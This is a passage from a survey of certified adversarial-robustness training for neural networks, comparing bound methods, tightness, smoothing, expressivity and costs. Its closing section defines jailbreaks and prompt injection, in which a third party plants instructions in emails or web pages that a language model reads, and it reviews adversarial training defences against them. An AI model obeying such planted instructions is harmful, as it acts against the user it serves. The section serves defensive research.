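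The theorem doesn't cover CROWN, which is usually but not always tighter than IBP. It also concerns certified accuracy on a fixed set of images, whereas training lowers a loss on one set and researchers report accuracy on another. Still, it suggests that the optimisation is the likely cause.

### Jumps and rough loss surfaces

Jovanović and colleagues looked at how each bound changes when the weights change. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, one adjustable constant w, and the output

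ReLU(x + w) + 1.

For any w from −1 to 1, the lowest output is 1, because x = −1 turns the unit off. CROWN puts a line of slope 0 or 1 under the unit, whichever leaves the smaller error. The unit's input runs from w − 1 to w + 1, so CROWN uses slope 0 when w is zero or negative and slope 1 when w is positive. Slope 0 gives a lower bound of 1, and slope 1 gives (w − 1) + 1 = w. As w rises through zero, the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum stays at 1.

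At w = 0.01 the bound is 0.01 and rises with w, so an optimiser set to raise the bound will increase w. The bound won't return to 1 until w reaches 1, although decreasing w by 0.01 would have made it jump there immediately. In a large network, every undecided ReLU can cause such a jump.

With hBox, the bound jumps when a unit stops being undecided. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x + w) and the output is their difference, which is always zero. While the units are undecided, hBox lets each vary separately between 0 and 1 + w, so the lower bound is −1 − w, which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both units are certain to be on, so hBox tracks them exactly and the bound jumps to 0.

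Neither IBP nor Wong and Kolter's relaxation has jumps. Wong and Kolter's slope, u/(u − l), moves gradually to 1 as a unit becomes certain to be on and to 0 as it becomes certain to be off. But the division in that slope causes a different problem, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. If every first-layer weight shifts by a multiple δ of its gradient, IBP's limits change along straight lines with occasional kinks. Wong and Kolter's limits become ratios of polynomials in δ, and the degree can multiply at every layer. With three linear layers of 100 units each, the degree could reach 60,000 in the worst case. Such a function can have a great many local optima where gradient steps get stuck. CROWN and CROWN-IBP have both jumps and sensitivity.

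Attempts to improve one property of a bound usually made another worse. Holding CROWN's lower slope at 1 removes the jump at w = 0 but creates a new one where a unit becomes certain to be off, because the lower line changes abruptly there from the unit's input to zero. Keeping the sloping line for those units too makes the bound continuous but much looser. Both versions trained worse networks than CROWN did, and none of the modifications in the study beat IBP.

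In a further experiment, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately varied tightness and jumps. They loosened IBP by widening each interval by ω at both ends before every ReLU, then compared this with versions that widened the intervals by changing amounts of at most ω. Those versions had strictly tighter bounds but added jumps. The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST.

| Version of loosened IBP | ω = 0.01 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
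|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest, no jumps | 85.4% | 80.0% | 73.4% |
| Tighter, fewest jumps | 85.8% | 81.8% | 78.3% |
| Tighter, 100 times as many jumps | 86.1% | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| Tighter, 1,000 times as many jumps | 86.1% | 57.0% | 11.3% |

Training with the tighter bound produced the better network when there were few jumps. When there were many large jumps, training failed completely, and the network scored about 11.3 per cent, which it could get by calling every digit a one. These results are the best evidence in the study, because comparisons between CROWN and IBP change many things at once.

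### Tight bounds do well on small perturbation sets

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, reached a similar diagnosis by measuring how much the loss varied along each gradient step. They trained CIFAR-10 networks while slowly raising ε to 8/255. Early on, when ε was small, the tighter relaxations gave lower losses (0.85 for Wong and Kolter's and 1.20 for CROWN-IBP) than IBP (1.64). But their losses also varied much more, and by the end IBP had the lowest test error of the three.

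Lee and colleagues start their explanation from the linear function g·x + b that a relaxation uses to bound each margin. Both g and b depend on the weights, but in IBP g is always zero. They derived a limit on how much the loss gradient can change between two updates. The limit includes terms for how g depends on the weights, and these terms are zero for IBP. One of them is proportional to ε and doesn't shrink when the updates get smaller, which fits the observation that the problems get worse as ε grows. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory assumes a smoothness that CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox lack. The objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the measurements.

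Lee and colleagues then designed a relaxation that is both tight and smooth. It resembles CROWN-IBP, but it uses one gradient step to choose lower slopes that tighten the bound. That step tends to push slopes to zero, which also makes g vary less. Setting all the slopes to zero gave a smooth loss but a looser bound and worse networks.

| Certified accuracy | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Wong and Kolter's | Lee and colleagues' |
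|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 96.48% | 97.90% | 96.81% | 97.64% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 89.55% | 83.72% | 52.15% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% | 22.13% |

So the paradox appears mostly with large perturbation sets, the only kind that Jovanović and colleagues tested in their main comparison. The same pattern appears in the mixtures of IBP and CROWN-IBP that performed best for Kaulen and colleagues.

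Lee and colleagues certified each network with the bound used to train it. This probably understates IBP's certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, where a complete verifier can prove noticeably more. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) instead used one complete verifier for every network. On CNN5, a CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 weights, training with CROWN still gave 53.16 per cent certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, compared with 45.36 per cent for IBP. On CNN3, a smaller network, IBP was slightly ahead, at 37.69 per cent to CROWN's 36.72.

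### How IBP training reshapes the weights

A smooth loss would help little if IBP's bound stayed as loose as it is on an ordinary network. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), Mao, Müller and colleagues, the group that designed TAPS, studied how training tightens the bound. They measured tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains the true outputs, divided by the width of IBP's box. This ratio is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when its bound is very loose.

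In a linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the true width is proportional to |W₂W₁|, while the width IBP computes is proportional to |W₂||W₁|. Positive and negative contributions can cancel in the first product but not in the second. The two widths are equal only if, for each pair of input and output, all paths through the hidden units contribute with the same sign.

In the small network from earlier, training brings the signs into agreement. The margin is 2 − w₁ ReLU(x) − w₂ ReLU(−x), so x acts on it with strength −w₁ through one unit and w₂ through the other. These strengths start at −1 and 3. After the two IBP updates worked out earlier, they are 0.440 and 1.560. They now have the same sign, so the bound is exact. The margin originally peaked at x = 0, but after the updates it increases with x for all x.

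Such alignment severely restricts what a network can compute. For two linear layers with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, IBP bounds are exact only if 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined weight matrix determine the rest. When d = 10, 19 signs determine the other 81.

Before training, a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden units has a tightness ratio of only about 0.056, and the ratio falls exponentially with depth. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the ratio, so the smaller initial weights that Shi and colleagues use stop the bounds from exploding without making them relatively more accurate. For linear networks, under some conditions on the weights, Mao and colleagues prove that updates which reduce the part of the IBP loss due to ε do not reduce tightness. They formalised their proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematics.

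They measured the size of the effect on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, taking the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier papers.

| Training | ε | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
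| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, standard accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, the network with the best certified accuracy is one on which IBP's box is about 30 times too wide, because a good verifier can compensate for the loose bound. At 8/255, the verifier is less able to compensate, and the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy.

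The restriction also shows up on the training images. With IBP training at ε = 2/255, the share of training images certified peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though a deeper network should fit them better. Extra width worked better, but the gains were small. Doubling the width of a standard seven-layer network raised SABR's certified accuracy on test images from 62.84 to 63.28 per cent at 2/255, but plain IBP's fell from 34.17 to 33.98 per cent at 8/255.

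### When certified training is less robust

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found that certified training often lowers robust accuracy as well as standard accuracy, so the loss of standard accuracy is not simply a trade for robustness. They trained networks of the same design with adversarial training and with several certified bounds, then ran a strong version of AutoAttack on all of them. The table gives the share of test images still classified correctly.

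| Perturbation set | Adversarial training | Wong and Kolter's bound | CROWN-IBP | IBP | IBP, Shi and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, box, ε = 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 50.2% | 47.4% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, box, ε = 8/255 | 30.2% | 22.5% | 32.7% | 29.2% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean ball, radius 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% | 22.0% | 32.0% | 15.1% |
| MNIST, box, ε = 0.3 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 90.9% | 94.2% |

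Adversarial training clearly beat the certified methods on CIFAR-10 for the small box and the Euclidean ball. It lost to them on MNIST at every box size tested, and narrowly on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Among the certified methods, Wong and Kolter's bound, the tightest in the comparison, did best for the small box and best by far for the Euclidean ball. De Bartolomeis and colleagues conclude that the paradox fails in these settings. The ranking doesn't fully follow tightness, since IBP beat CROWN-IBP on the ball. But that isn't a clean test, because CROWN-IBP training gradually shifted to the IBP bound.

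AutoAttack may miss more failures on adversarially trained networks than on certified ones, which would overstate the robustness of adversarial training. One of their experiments largely removes this doubt. In it, the adversary may move an image by at most ε along any one of k random, mutually orthogonal directions. Searching k lines is easy, so the trainer can use essentially the true worst-case loss, and the evaluator can measure true robust accuracy. Training on Wong and Kolter's bound still did worse than training on this loss. On CIFAR-10, the gap reached 15 percentage points in standard accuracy and 5 in robust accuracy. On synthetic data with two classes on concentric spheres in ten dimensions, it reached 25 and 45 points.

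The gap grew when De Bartolomeis and colleagues allowed more directions and, in other experiments, when they raised ε or moved the two spheres closer together. In each case, more ReLUs were undecided during training. Relaxations lose accuracy at undecided ReLUs, so they suspect that the enlarged set of outputs crosses the boundary between classes and training then pushes the network away from a good boundary. They acknowledge that they can't change the number of undecided ReLUs while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation. The study also leaves out mixed losses, which were designed to avoid much of this damage.

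### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and roughness are the obstacle, one can try to remove them and keep the tight bound. Balauca and colleagues replace the loss at weights θ with its average over nearby weights,

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + noise),

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. They prove that the averaged loss has no jumps and is differentiable everywhere, unless the original loss grows extremely fast. The choice of σ matters, because too little noise leaves the bad local minima in place and too much moves or erases the good ones.

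In the one-unit example, CROWN's bound at w = 0.01 had a slope of +1, which led the optimiser away from the better value just below zero. With σ = 0.1, the averaged bound has a slope of about −3.4 at the same point, so the optimiser lowers w past zero to the better side.

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network. Balauca and colleagues' first method, PGPE, draws random changes to the weights, tries each change and its opposite, and moves towards whichever gives the lower loss. It needs no gradients, so it works even for relaxations that have none, but it is very slow. Each update tests 256 networks to explore only 128 directions. Each run started from an adversarially trained network. The table compares PGPE with ordinary gradient training on CNN3.

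| Certified accuracy | IBP, gradients | CROWN, gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beat IBP in all four settings. But IBP with ordinary gradients still gave the best result at the two larger radii. Balauca and colleagues think networks need IBP's stronger restriction at those radii.

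The second method, RGS, averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed copies of the weights. It only doubles the computation and can be 40 times as fast as PGPE. On CNN5 at ε = 2/255, RGS raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 53.16 to 54.91 per cent. A carefully tuned MTL-IBP reached 53.81 per cent. On a wider version of CNN5 with 1.25 million weights, CROWN with RGS reached 59.34 per cent and MTL-IBP reached 56.36 per cent.

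The theory does not easily explain the success of RGS. In the one-unit example, the slope is 1 above the jump and 0 below it, so averaging slopes gives about +0.54 and still moves w in the wrong direction. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the gradient of the averaged loss where the original loss jumps. Yet on MNIST at ε = 0.1, RGS did slightly better than PGPE, with 91.88 per cent. Removing jumps may therefore not be the main reason smoothing helps, and Balauca and colleagues say the paradox may have other causes.

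Computation limits the method more than accuracy does. Training CNN7, the seven-layer network with 17.2 million weights that most comparisons use, takes too much computation with CROWN. MTL-IBP certified 63.24 per cent on that network, more than CROWN with RGS did on the smaller ones. With a fixed amount of computation, a loose bound and a large network may therefore work better than a tight bound and a small network. AD-CERT, the leading method for ReLU networks in the 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues, who also developed it, takes its upper bound from IBP too.

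*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) proposes another way to train with a tighter relaxation. It encloses the outputs in zonotopes and trains with a set of gradients instead of one, on the grounds that using the enclosure only to bound the loss discards much of its information.

### What networks can represent under tighter relaxations

Better optimisation would help little if tighter relaxations did not allow better networks. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions can be computed by some ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every box of inputs.

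For every monotonic piecewise linear function of one variable, some ReLU network computes the function and has exact IBP bounds. No such network exists for |x| or any other non-monotonic function. This fits the small example, where IBP's bound became exact only once training had removed the peak in the margin. CROWN with a fixed lower slope can also give exact bounds for every convex function, including |x|. So can the triangle relaxation, which keeps both lower lines at once and is the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. For the same convex function, the triangle relaxation is exact on exponentially more networks than CROWN with its lower slope fixed at 0. Baader and colleagues infer that training with tighter relaxations could yield better networks if someone solved the optimisation problem. An older theorem somewhat weakens this hypothesis by showing that networks with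 nearly exact IBP bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes.

With two or more inputs, even the triangle relaxation can give inexact bounds for very simple functions. For example, the larger of x and y equals y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 and IBP gives 2. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function lets the triangle relaxation give exact bounds on every box, even though evaluating the function at two corners of the box is enough to find them.

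Relaxations that treat several ReLUs together can do better. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by at least one network that such a relaxation bounds exactly. Relaxations that treat each ReLU separately can't do this for every such function. They also prove that multi-neuron bounds can still be arbitrarily loose on some networks, and suggest designing training methods to look for the networks that can be bounded exactly. This would take even more computation than CROWN.

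## What does provable robustness cost in accuracy and computing?

One way to measure the drawbacks of provable robustness is to train the same network twice, once purely against attacks and once to make it easier to verify. De Palma published four such pairs in February 2026. In each pair, the first network, called the teacher, was trained against ten-step PGD attacks. The second, called the student, has the same seven-layer design but was trained with CC-Dist, which combines attacks with IBP bounds and trains the student to imitate the teacher's features.

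### The same network with and without a proof

Verifying the teachers takes so long that De Palma ran the verifier for them on only the first 500 test images. ImageNet64 is a version of ImageNet with smaller images.

| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified, first 500 images | Certified, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | not run |
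| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% | not run |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% | not run |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% | 27.88% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% | not run |
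| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% | 13.96% |

The 1.2 per cent in the first row is only the robust accuracy that has been proved for the teacher, and its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere below 73.26 per cent. The student's must lie between 64.60 and 70.71 per cent, and at ε = 8/255 the range narrows to between 35.52 and 36.80 per cent.

These ranges use the certified figures for all images because the first 500 can be unrepresentative. On ImageNet64, the student's certified accuracy is 5.6 per cent on the first 500 images and 13.96 per cent overall, a difference too large to be due to chance.

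At ε = 2/255, the student's standard accuracy is 6.68 points lower than the teacher's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 2.55 points lower. The teacher still has the higher true robust accuracy if AutoAttack overstated the teacher's by less than 2.55 points, but the student has the higher one if the overstatement exceeds 8.66 points. Results on the small networks that exact solvers could check at small ε suggest an overstatement of about one point, which would favour the teacher, but nobody has run such a check on a network like this one.

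At ε = 8/255 the student loses 23 points of standard accuracy. Robustness itself accounts for some of the student's low accuracy, since the teacher trained for 8/255 is ten points less accurate than the one trained for 2/255. The student's accuracy falls by 26 points over the same change in ε, so the larger perturbation set reduces accuracy far more for a provable network.

On MNIST, provable robustness requires almost no loss of accuracy. Melis and colleagues compared students trained with AD-CERT, the other distillation method, with their teachers. At ε = 0.3, the teacher had 99.43 per cent standard accuracy and 93.83 per cent under AutoAttack, while the student had 98.85 per cent standard accuracy and 93.98 per cent certified accuracy. The student's proven minimum robust accuracy is above the teacher's measured maximum, so the student is certainly at least as robust, though its standard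 accuracy is 0.58 points lower. A better adversarially trained teacher might reverse that narrow result.

Melis and colleagues report the teachers' certified accuracy as approximately zero, but they tried to verify only ten images per teacher. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true certified accuracy of about 25 per cent.

Both sets of teachers are fairly small networks by the standards of adversarial training. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using a much larger network and generated training images. The highest certified accuracy mentioned so far for that perturbation set is SortNet's 41.78 per cent, also with generated images. A future attack could lower the AutoAttack figure but not the certified one. Part of the 32-point difference comes from network size, because verifiers cannot handle networks as large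 as the best adversarially trained ones.

### Comparing methods after thorough tuning

Published results for certified training depend heavily on how carefully researchers tuned settings such as the learning rate, the ε schedule and the weight on the IBP bound. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, reran the main methods with common training schedules and verification, and with systematically tuned settings. Almost every method improved on its published results, and the newer methods' advantage shrank considerably. The benchmark also found that certified networks trained by different methods make many of the same mistakes.

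Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing methods by one tuned result each is still misleading. Suppose one network has 79 per cent standard and 63 per cent certified accuracy, and another has 78 and 64. Neither is better on both measures, and training either network with a different weight on the bound might have given it the other's accuracies. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared each method's whole trade-off curve. A network is on the curve if no other network found with the same method is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

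For each method and benchmark, they ran 300 trials with an optimiser that chose new settings based on earlier results. Running a complete verifier on every trial would have been too slow, so the search used certified accuracy from fast incomplete verifiers. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN then checked the networks on the resulting curve. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the rank correlation between the fast and complete results was only 0.33 across ten networks, so the search may have missed better settings there.

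The table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. Results for the first four methods come from Kaulen and colleagues, who list two networks for each comparison. The table uses the one with the higher certified accuracy. The other three rows come from each method's own publication.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
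| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

Older methods had been badly under-tuned. The original CROWN-IBP paper reported 71.52 per cent standard and 53.97 per cent certified accuracy at ε = 2/255. One of the retuned networks reached 76.78 and 59.86 per cent, more than five points higher on both. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the gain for IBP and CROWN-IBP to spending more of training on the clean loss and moving gradually to the certified loss, a transition later work had dropped.

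Retuning also weakens the case for distillation. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP has a certified accuracy about 2.5 points higher than either distillation method, although CC-Dist has clearly higher standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, another retuned SABR network nearly matches CC-Dist, with 81.96 per cent standard and 64.11 per cent certified accuracy. Nobody has yet retuned CC-Dist or AD-CERT with the same search, which might improve them too.

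At ε = 8/255, the ReLU methods barely differ in certified accuracy. AD-CERT leads retuned IBP by 0.49 points, but when Kaulen and colleagues retrained their networks from three random seeds, the standard deviation was as high as half a point. Shi and colleagues' version of IBP certified 34.97 per cent in 2021, so five years of work on ReLU networks have added less than one point. The newer methods have somewhat higher standard accuracy, though. Progress at 2/255 has been greater, from just over 60 per cent with COLT in 2020 to 65.08 with AD-CERT now. MNIST at ε = 0.3 looks saturated, with retuned IBP certifying 94.00 per cent and AD-CERT 93.98.

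The figures in the table probably all overstate how well these networks would do on new images, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images as a separate validation set. The curves tuned on test images were better throughout for every method at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255, though training on fewer images may itself have lowered accuracy slightly in the repeated search.

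### Training and verification time

Melis and colleagues express the time for one training update as a multiple of T, the time for an ordinary forward and backward pass through the network. M is the number of attack steps.

| Training method | Cost of one update | With ten attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | T | T |
| IBP | 2T | 2T |
| PGD | (M + 1)T | 11T |
| SABR or MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 12T |
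| AD-CERT | (M + 2)T, plus a forward pass of the teacher | slightly more than 12T |

TAPS needs far more computation because it attacks each class separately. If IBP covers half of the network and the attack covers the other half, an update with ten classes and ten attack steps takes about 56T.

By this count, IBP training should take less than a fifth as long as ten-step adversarial training, but certified training usually needs many more passes through the data. De Palma trained the CIFAR-10 teachers for 30 passes, which took about 37 minutes. The students were trained for 160 passes at ε = 2/255 and 260 at 8/255, which took about four and a half hours at either setting.

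The counts are also only approximate. At 8/255 the student's training used a single attack step, so each pass should have taken just over a quarter as long as one of the teacher's, but the measured times work out to 64 seconds per pass for the student and 74 for the teacher.

Verification then adds a cost that adversarial training does not have. De Palma estimated it from the first 500 images of each test set.

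| Images and ε | Training the teacher | Training the student | Verifying the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.6 hours | 4.5 hours | 30 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 3 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 9.6 hours | 15 hours | 77 hours |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 30 hours | 90 hours | 336 hours |

On CIFAR-10, verification takes ten times as long at the smaller perturbation radius, 2/255, as at 8/255. Training at 8/255 relies so heavily on IBP that fast bounds settle most images, while many more images need branch and bound at 2/255. For the MTL-IBP networks that De Palma and colleagues published in 2023, fast bounds certified 51.35 per cent of images at 2/255, and the complete verifier raised this to 63.24 per cent. At 8/255, it raised the figure only from 34.64 to 35.44 per cent.

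Verifying the teacher would take far longer. If the verifier used its full 600-second limit on every CIFAR-10 test image that survives AutoAttack at 2/255, it would run for 51 days on one machine and might still prove almost none of them robust.

Kaulen and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds to verify each image. At 2/255, verifying the networks on one curve took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 for SABR. Each curve contains about ten networks, so each took roughly 130 to 145 hours. With a limit of 100 seconds, the totals fell to 208 and 227 hours, and the curves still contained most of the same networks. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these totals fell only six- to sevenfold. On TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved the time.

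A shorter time limit lowers certified accuracy slightly, so it is better suited to choosing between networks than to reporting a final figure. Kaulen and colleagues go further, arguing that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. Their argument is strongest for systems in use because, as De Palma acknowledges, branch and bound is too slow to check each input as it arrives, whereas IBP can do so in about the time of two ordinary predictions.

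### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

We can't tell from the experiments whether provable networks have to be less accurate or whether researchers haven't yet found more accurate ones. Two theorems about IBP address part of this question.

In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020), Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that any continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network whose IBP limits, for every box of inputs, are within a chosen tolerance, however small, of the function's true minimum and maximum. So if an accurate and robust classifier exists and its scores leave some margin, a ReLU network exists that IBP can prove robust in the same places.

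The theorem does not guarantee a network of practical size. The proof builds the function from small bumps placed on a grid over the input space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so a grid with ten points per input would have 10^3072 points. The theorem also gives no reason to think that training would find such a network.

A year later, however, the same three researchers proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that IBP cannot prove.

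A small example shows how both theorems can be true. Put three points on a line at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one in a different class from the others. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around all three for any ε below 1. Let the score be

s(x) = ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(−x − c) − t, where t is positive, c is not negative and c + t = 1.

The classifier predicts the middle class when the score is negative. The score changes sign at −1 and 1, so this classifier is robust for every ε below 1. But around the middle point, IBP computes its bound as if both ReLUs could reach ε − c at once, although x cannot be on both sides of zero. When ε is larger than c, IBP's upper bound on the score is 2(ε − c) − t, which is negative only if ε is below 1 − t/2.

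With t = 0.5, IBP proves robustness up to ε = 0.75, and with t = 0.1, up to 0.95. For any ε below 1 we can choose a t that works, as we would expect from the first theorem. But for any fixed t, IBP fails to prove robustness at some ε below 1, as it must by the second. Smaller values of t also leave a smaller margin at the middle point, unless larger weights make the whole function steeper.

Mirman and colleagues proved a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. For any ε below 1, there is a set of points, all at least 2 apart, that no such network can classify in a way that IBP proves robust at that ε. The number of points needed grows in proportion to 1/ε.

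A line of many points with alternating labels shows why. The score has to turn between one point and the next, and each turn needs a unit whose slope cancels the slopes of units already on. IBP adds the sizes of those slopes and ignores the cancellation, so its error grows with the number of turns. A deeper network can avoid this by building bumps that are each flat outside their own stretch of the line.

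Neither theorem quantifies how much accuracy a seven-layer network must lose on CIFAR-10. Together they suggest that the loss comes from limited size, limited depth and imperfect training, since IBP can in principle certify accurate networks at a fixed ε.

Describing the set of possible outputs differently can also remove a large error without changing the network. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* gives an example in which a network repeatedly updates a pair of numbers. Each update rotates the pair by 45 degrees, shrinks it to 85 per cent of its length and adds a small input of size at most ε. The pair never gets further than about 4.7ε from zero. But IBP must enclose each rotated box in a larger upright box, so its errors grow by a factor of 1.2 at every step. After 20 steps, its bound on each number is about 93ε and still rising. A disk doesn't grow when it rotates,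 so a bound computed with disks stays at 4.7ε.

SortNet provides experimental evidence that a different architecture can reduce the accuracy lost to provable robustness. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it certifies 4.55 points more than the best ReLU network in the table, with slightly higher standard accuracy. When trained with generated images as well, it certifies 41.78 per cent, above the 41.62 per cent that De Palma's teacher scored under AutoAttack. That SortNet model is therefore provably at least as robust as the teacher, though the teacher had less training data. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius.

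SortNet still loses standard accuracy. Trained without the generated images, it classifies 54.84 per cent of unaltered images correctly, 23 points below the teacher. It also trails the leading ReLU networks on the smaller perturbation sets, where branch and bound can make up for loose bounds. De Palma suggests training Lipschitz networks to imitate adversarially trained teachers as well, but has not yet tested this.

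## What replaces the maximum when the input is text?

The methods so far need an explicit perturbation set, such as a box around an image, and a loss that a program can compute. Both are hard to define for language models. Developers of these models worry mainly about two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce content its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else.

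### What changes with text

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but a token can only be swapped for another token, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which swap would raise the loss. Trying every possibility is infeasible, because an attacker who may append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10^90 suffixes to choose from.

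There is also no natural radius. Image perturbations need a limit because turning a cat into a dog should change the label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that jailbreaks have no such limit, because developers want to prevent harmful output whatever the prompt, so attackers may use any text. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists only one remaining constraint, that changes be discrete and in natural language. Taken literally, this rule is too permissive, since it counts a user as a successful attacker for having a model repeat a harmful passage that the user just typed.

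The third difficulty is deciding whether an attack worked. No formula determines whether a reply is harmful, so evaluators usually ask another language model. Rando and colleagues list several problems with such judges. Many count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool them. A defence that filters output with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while making the same mistakes as the judge. Unlike a misclassified image, which is a real failure, a jailbreak may be counted as successful only because the judge was wrong. The measured attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on the true one only if the judge's positive verdicts are correct.

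Prompt injection is better defined, because the right behaviour is whatever the model would have done without the injected text, and the attacker controls only the untrusted part of the input. Sometimes a program can check the outcome, for instance by detecting whether the model called a forbidden tool. The min-max problem therefore keeps roughly its original form, except that its perturbation set has no size limit.

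### Searching over tokens or embeddings

R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) searched over tokens for attacks during training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a variety of attacks. But a single attack took hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, so R2D2 updated its attacks only every several training steps.

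Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the token search by changing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model first turns tokens into. Unlike tokens, embeddings can change gradually. Their method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), adds a vector to each embedding in the prompt and adjusts these vectors with ten gradient steps. Each vector's length is at most 5 to 10 per cent of the average embedding length.

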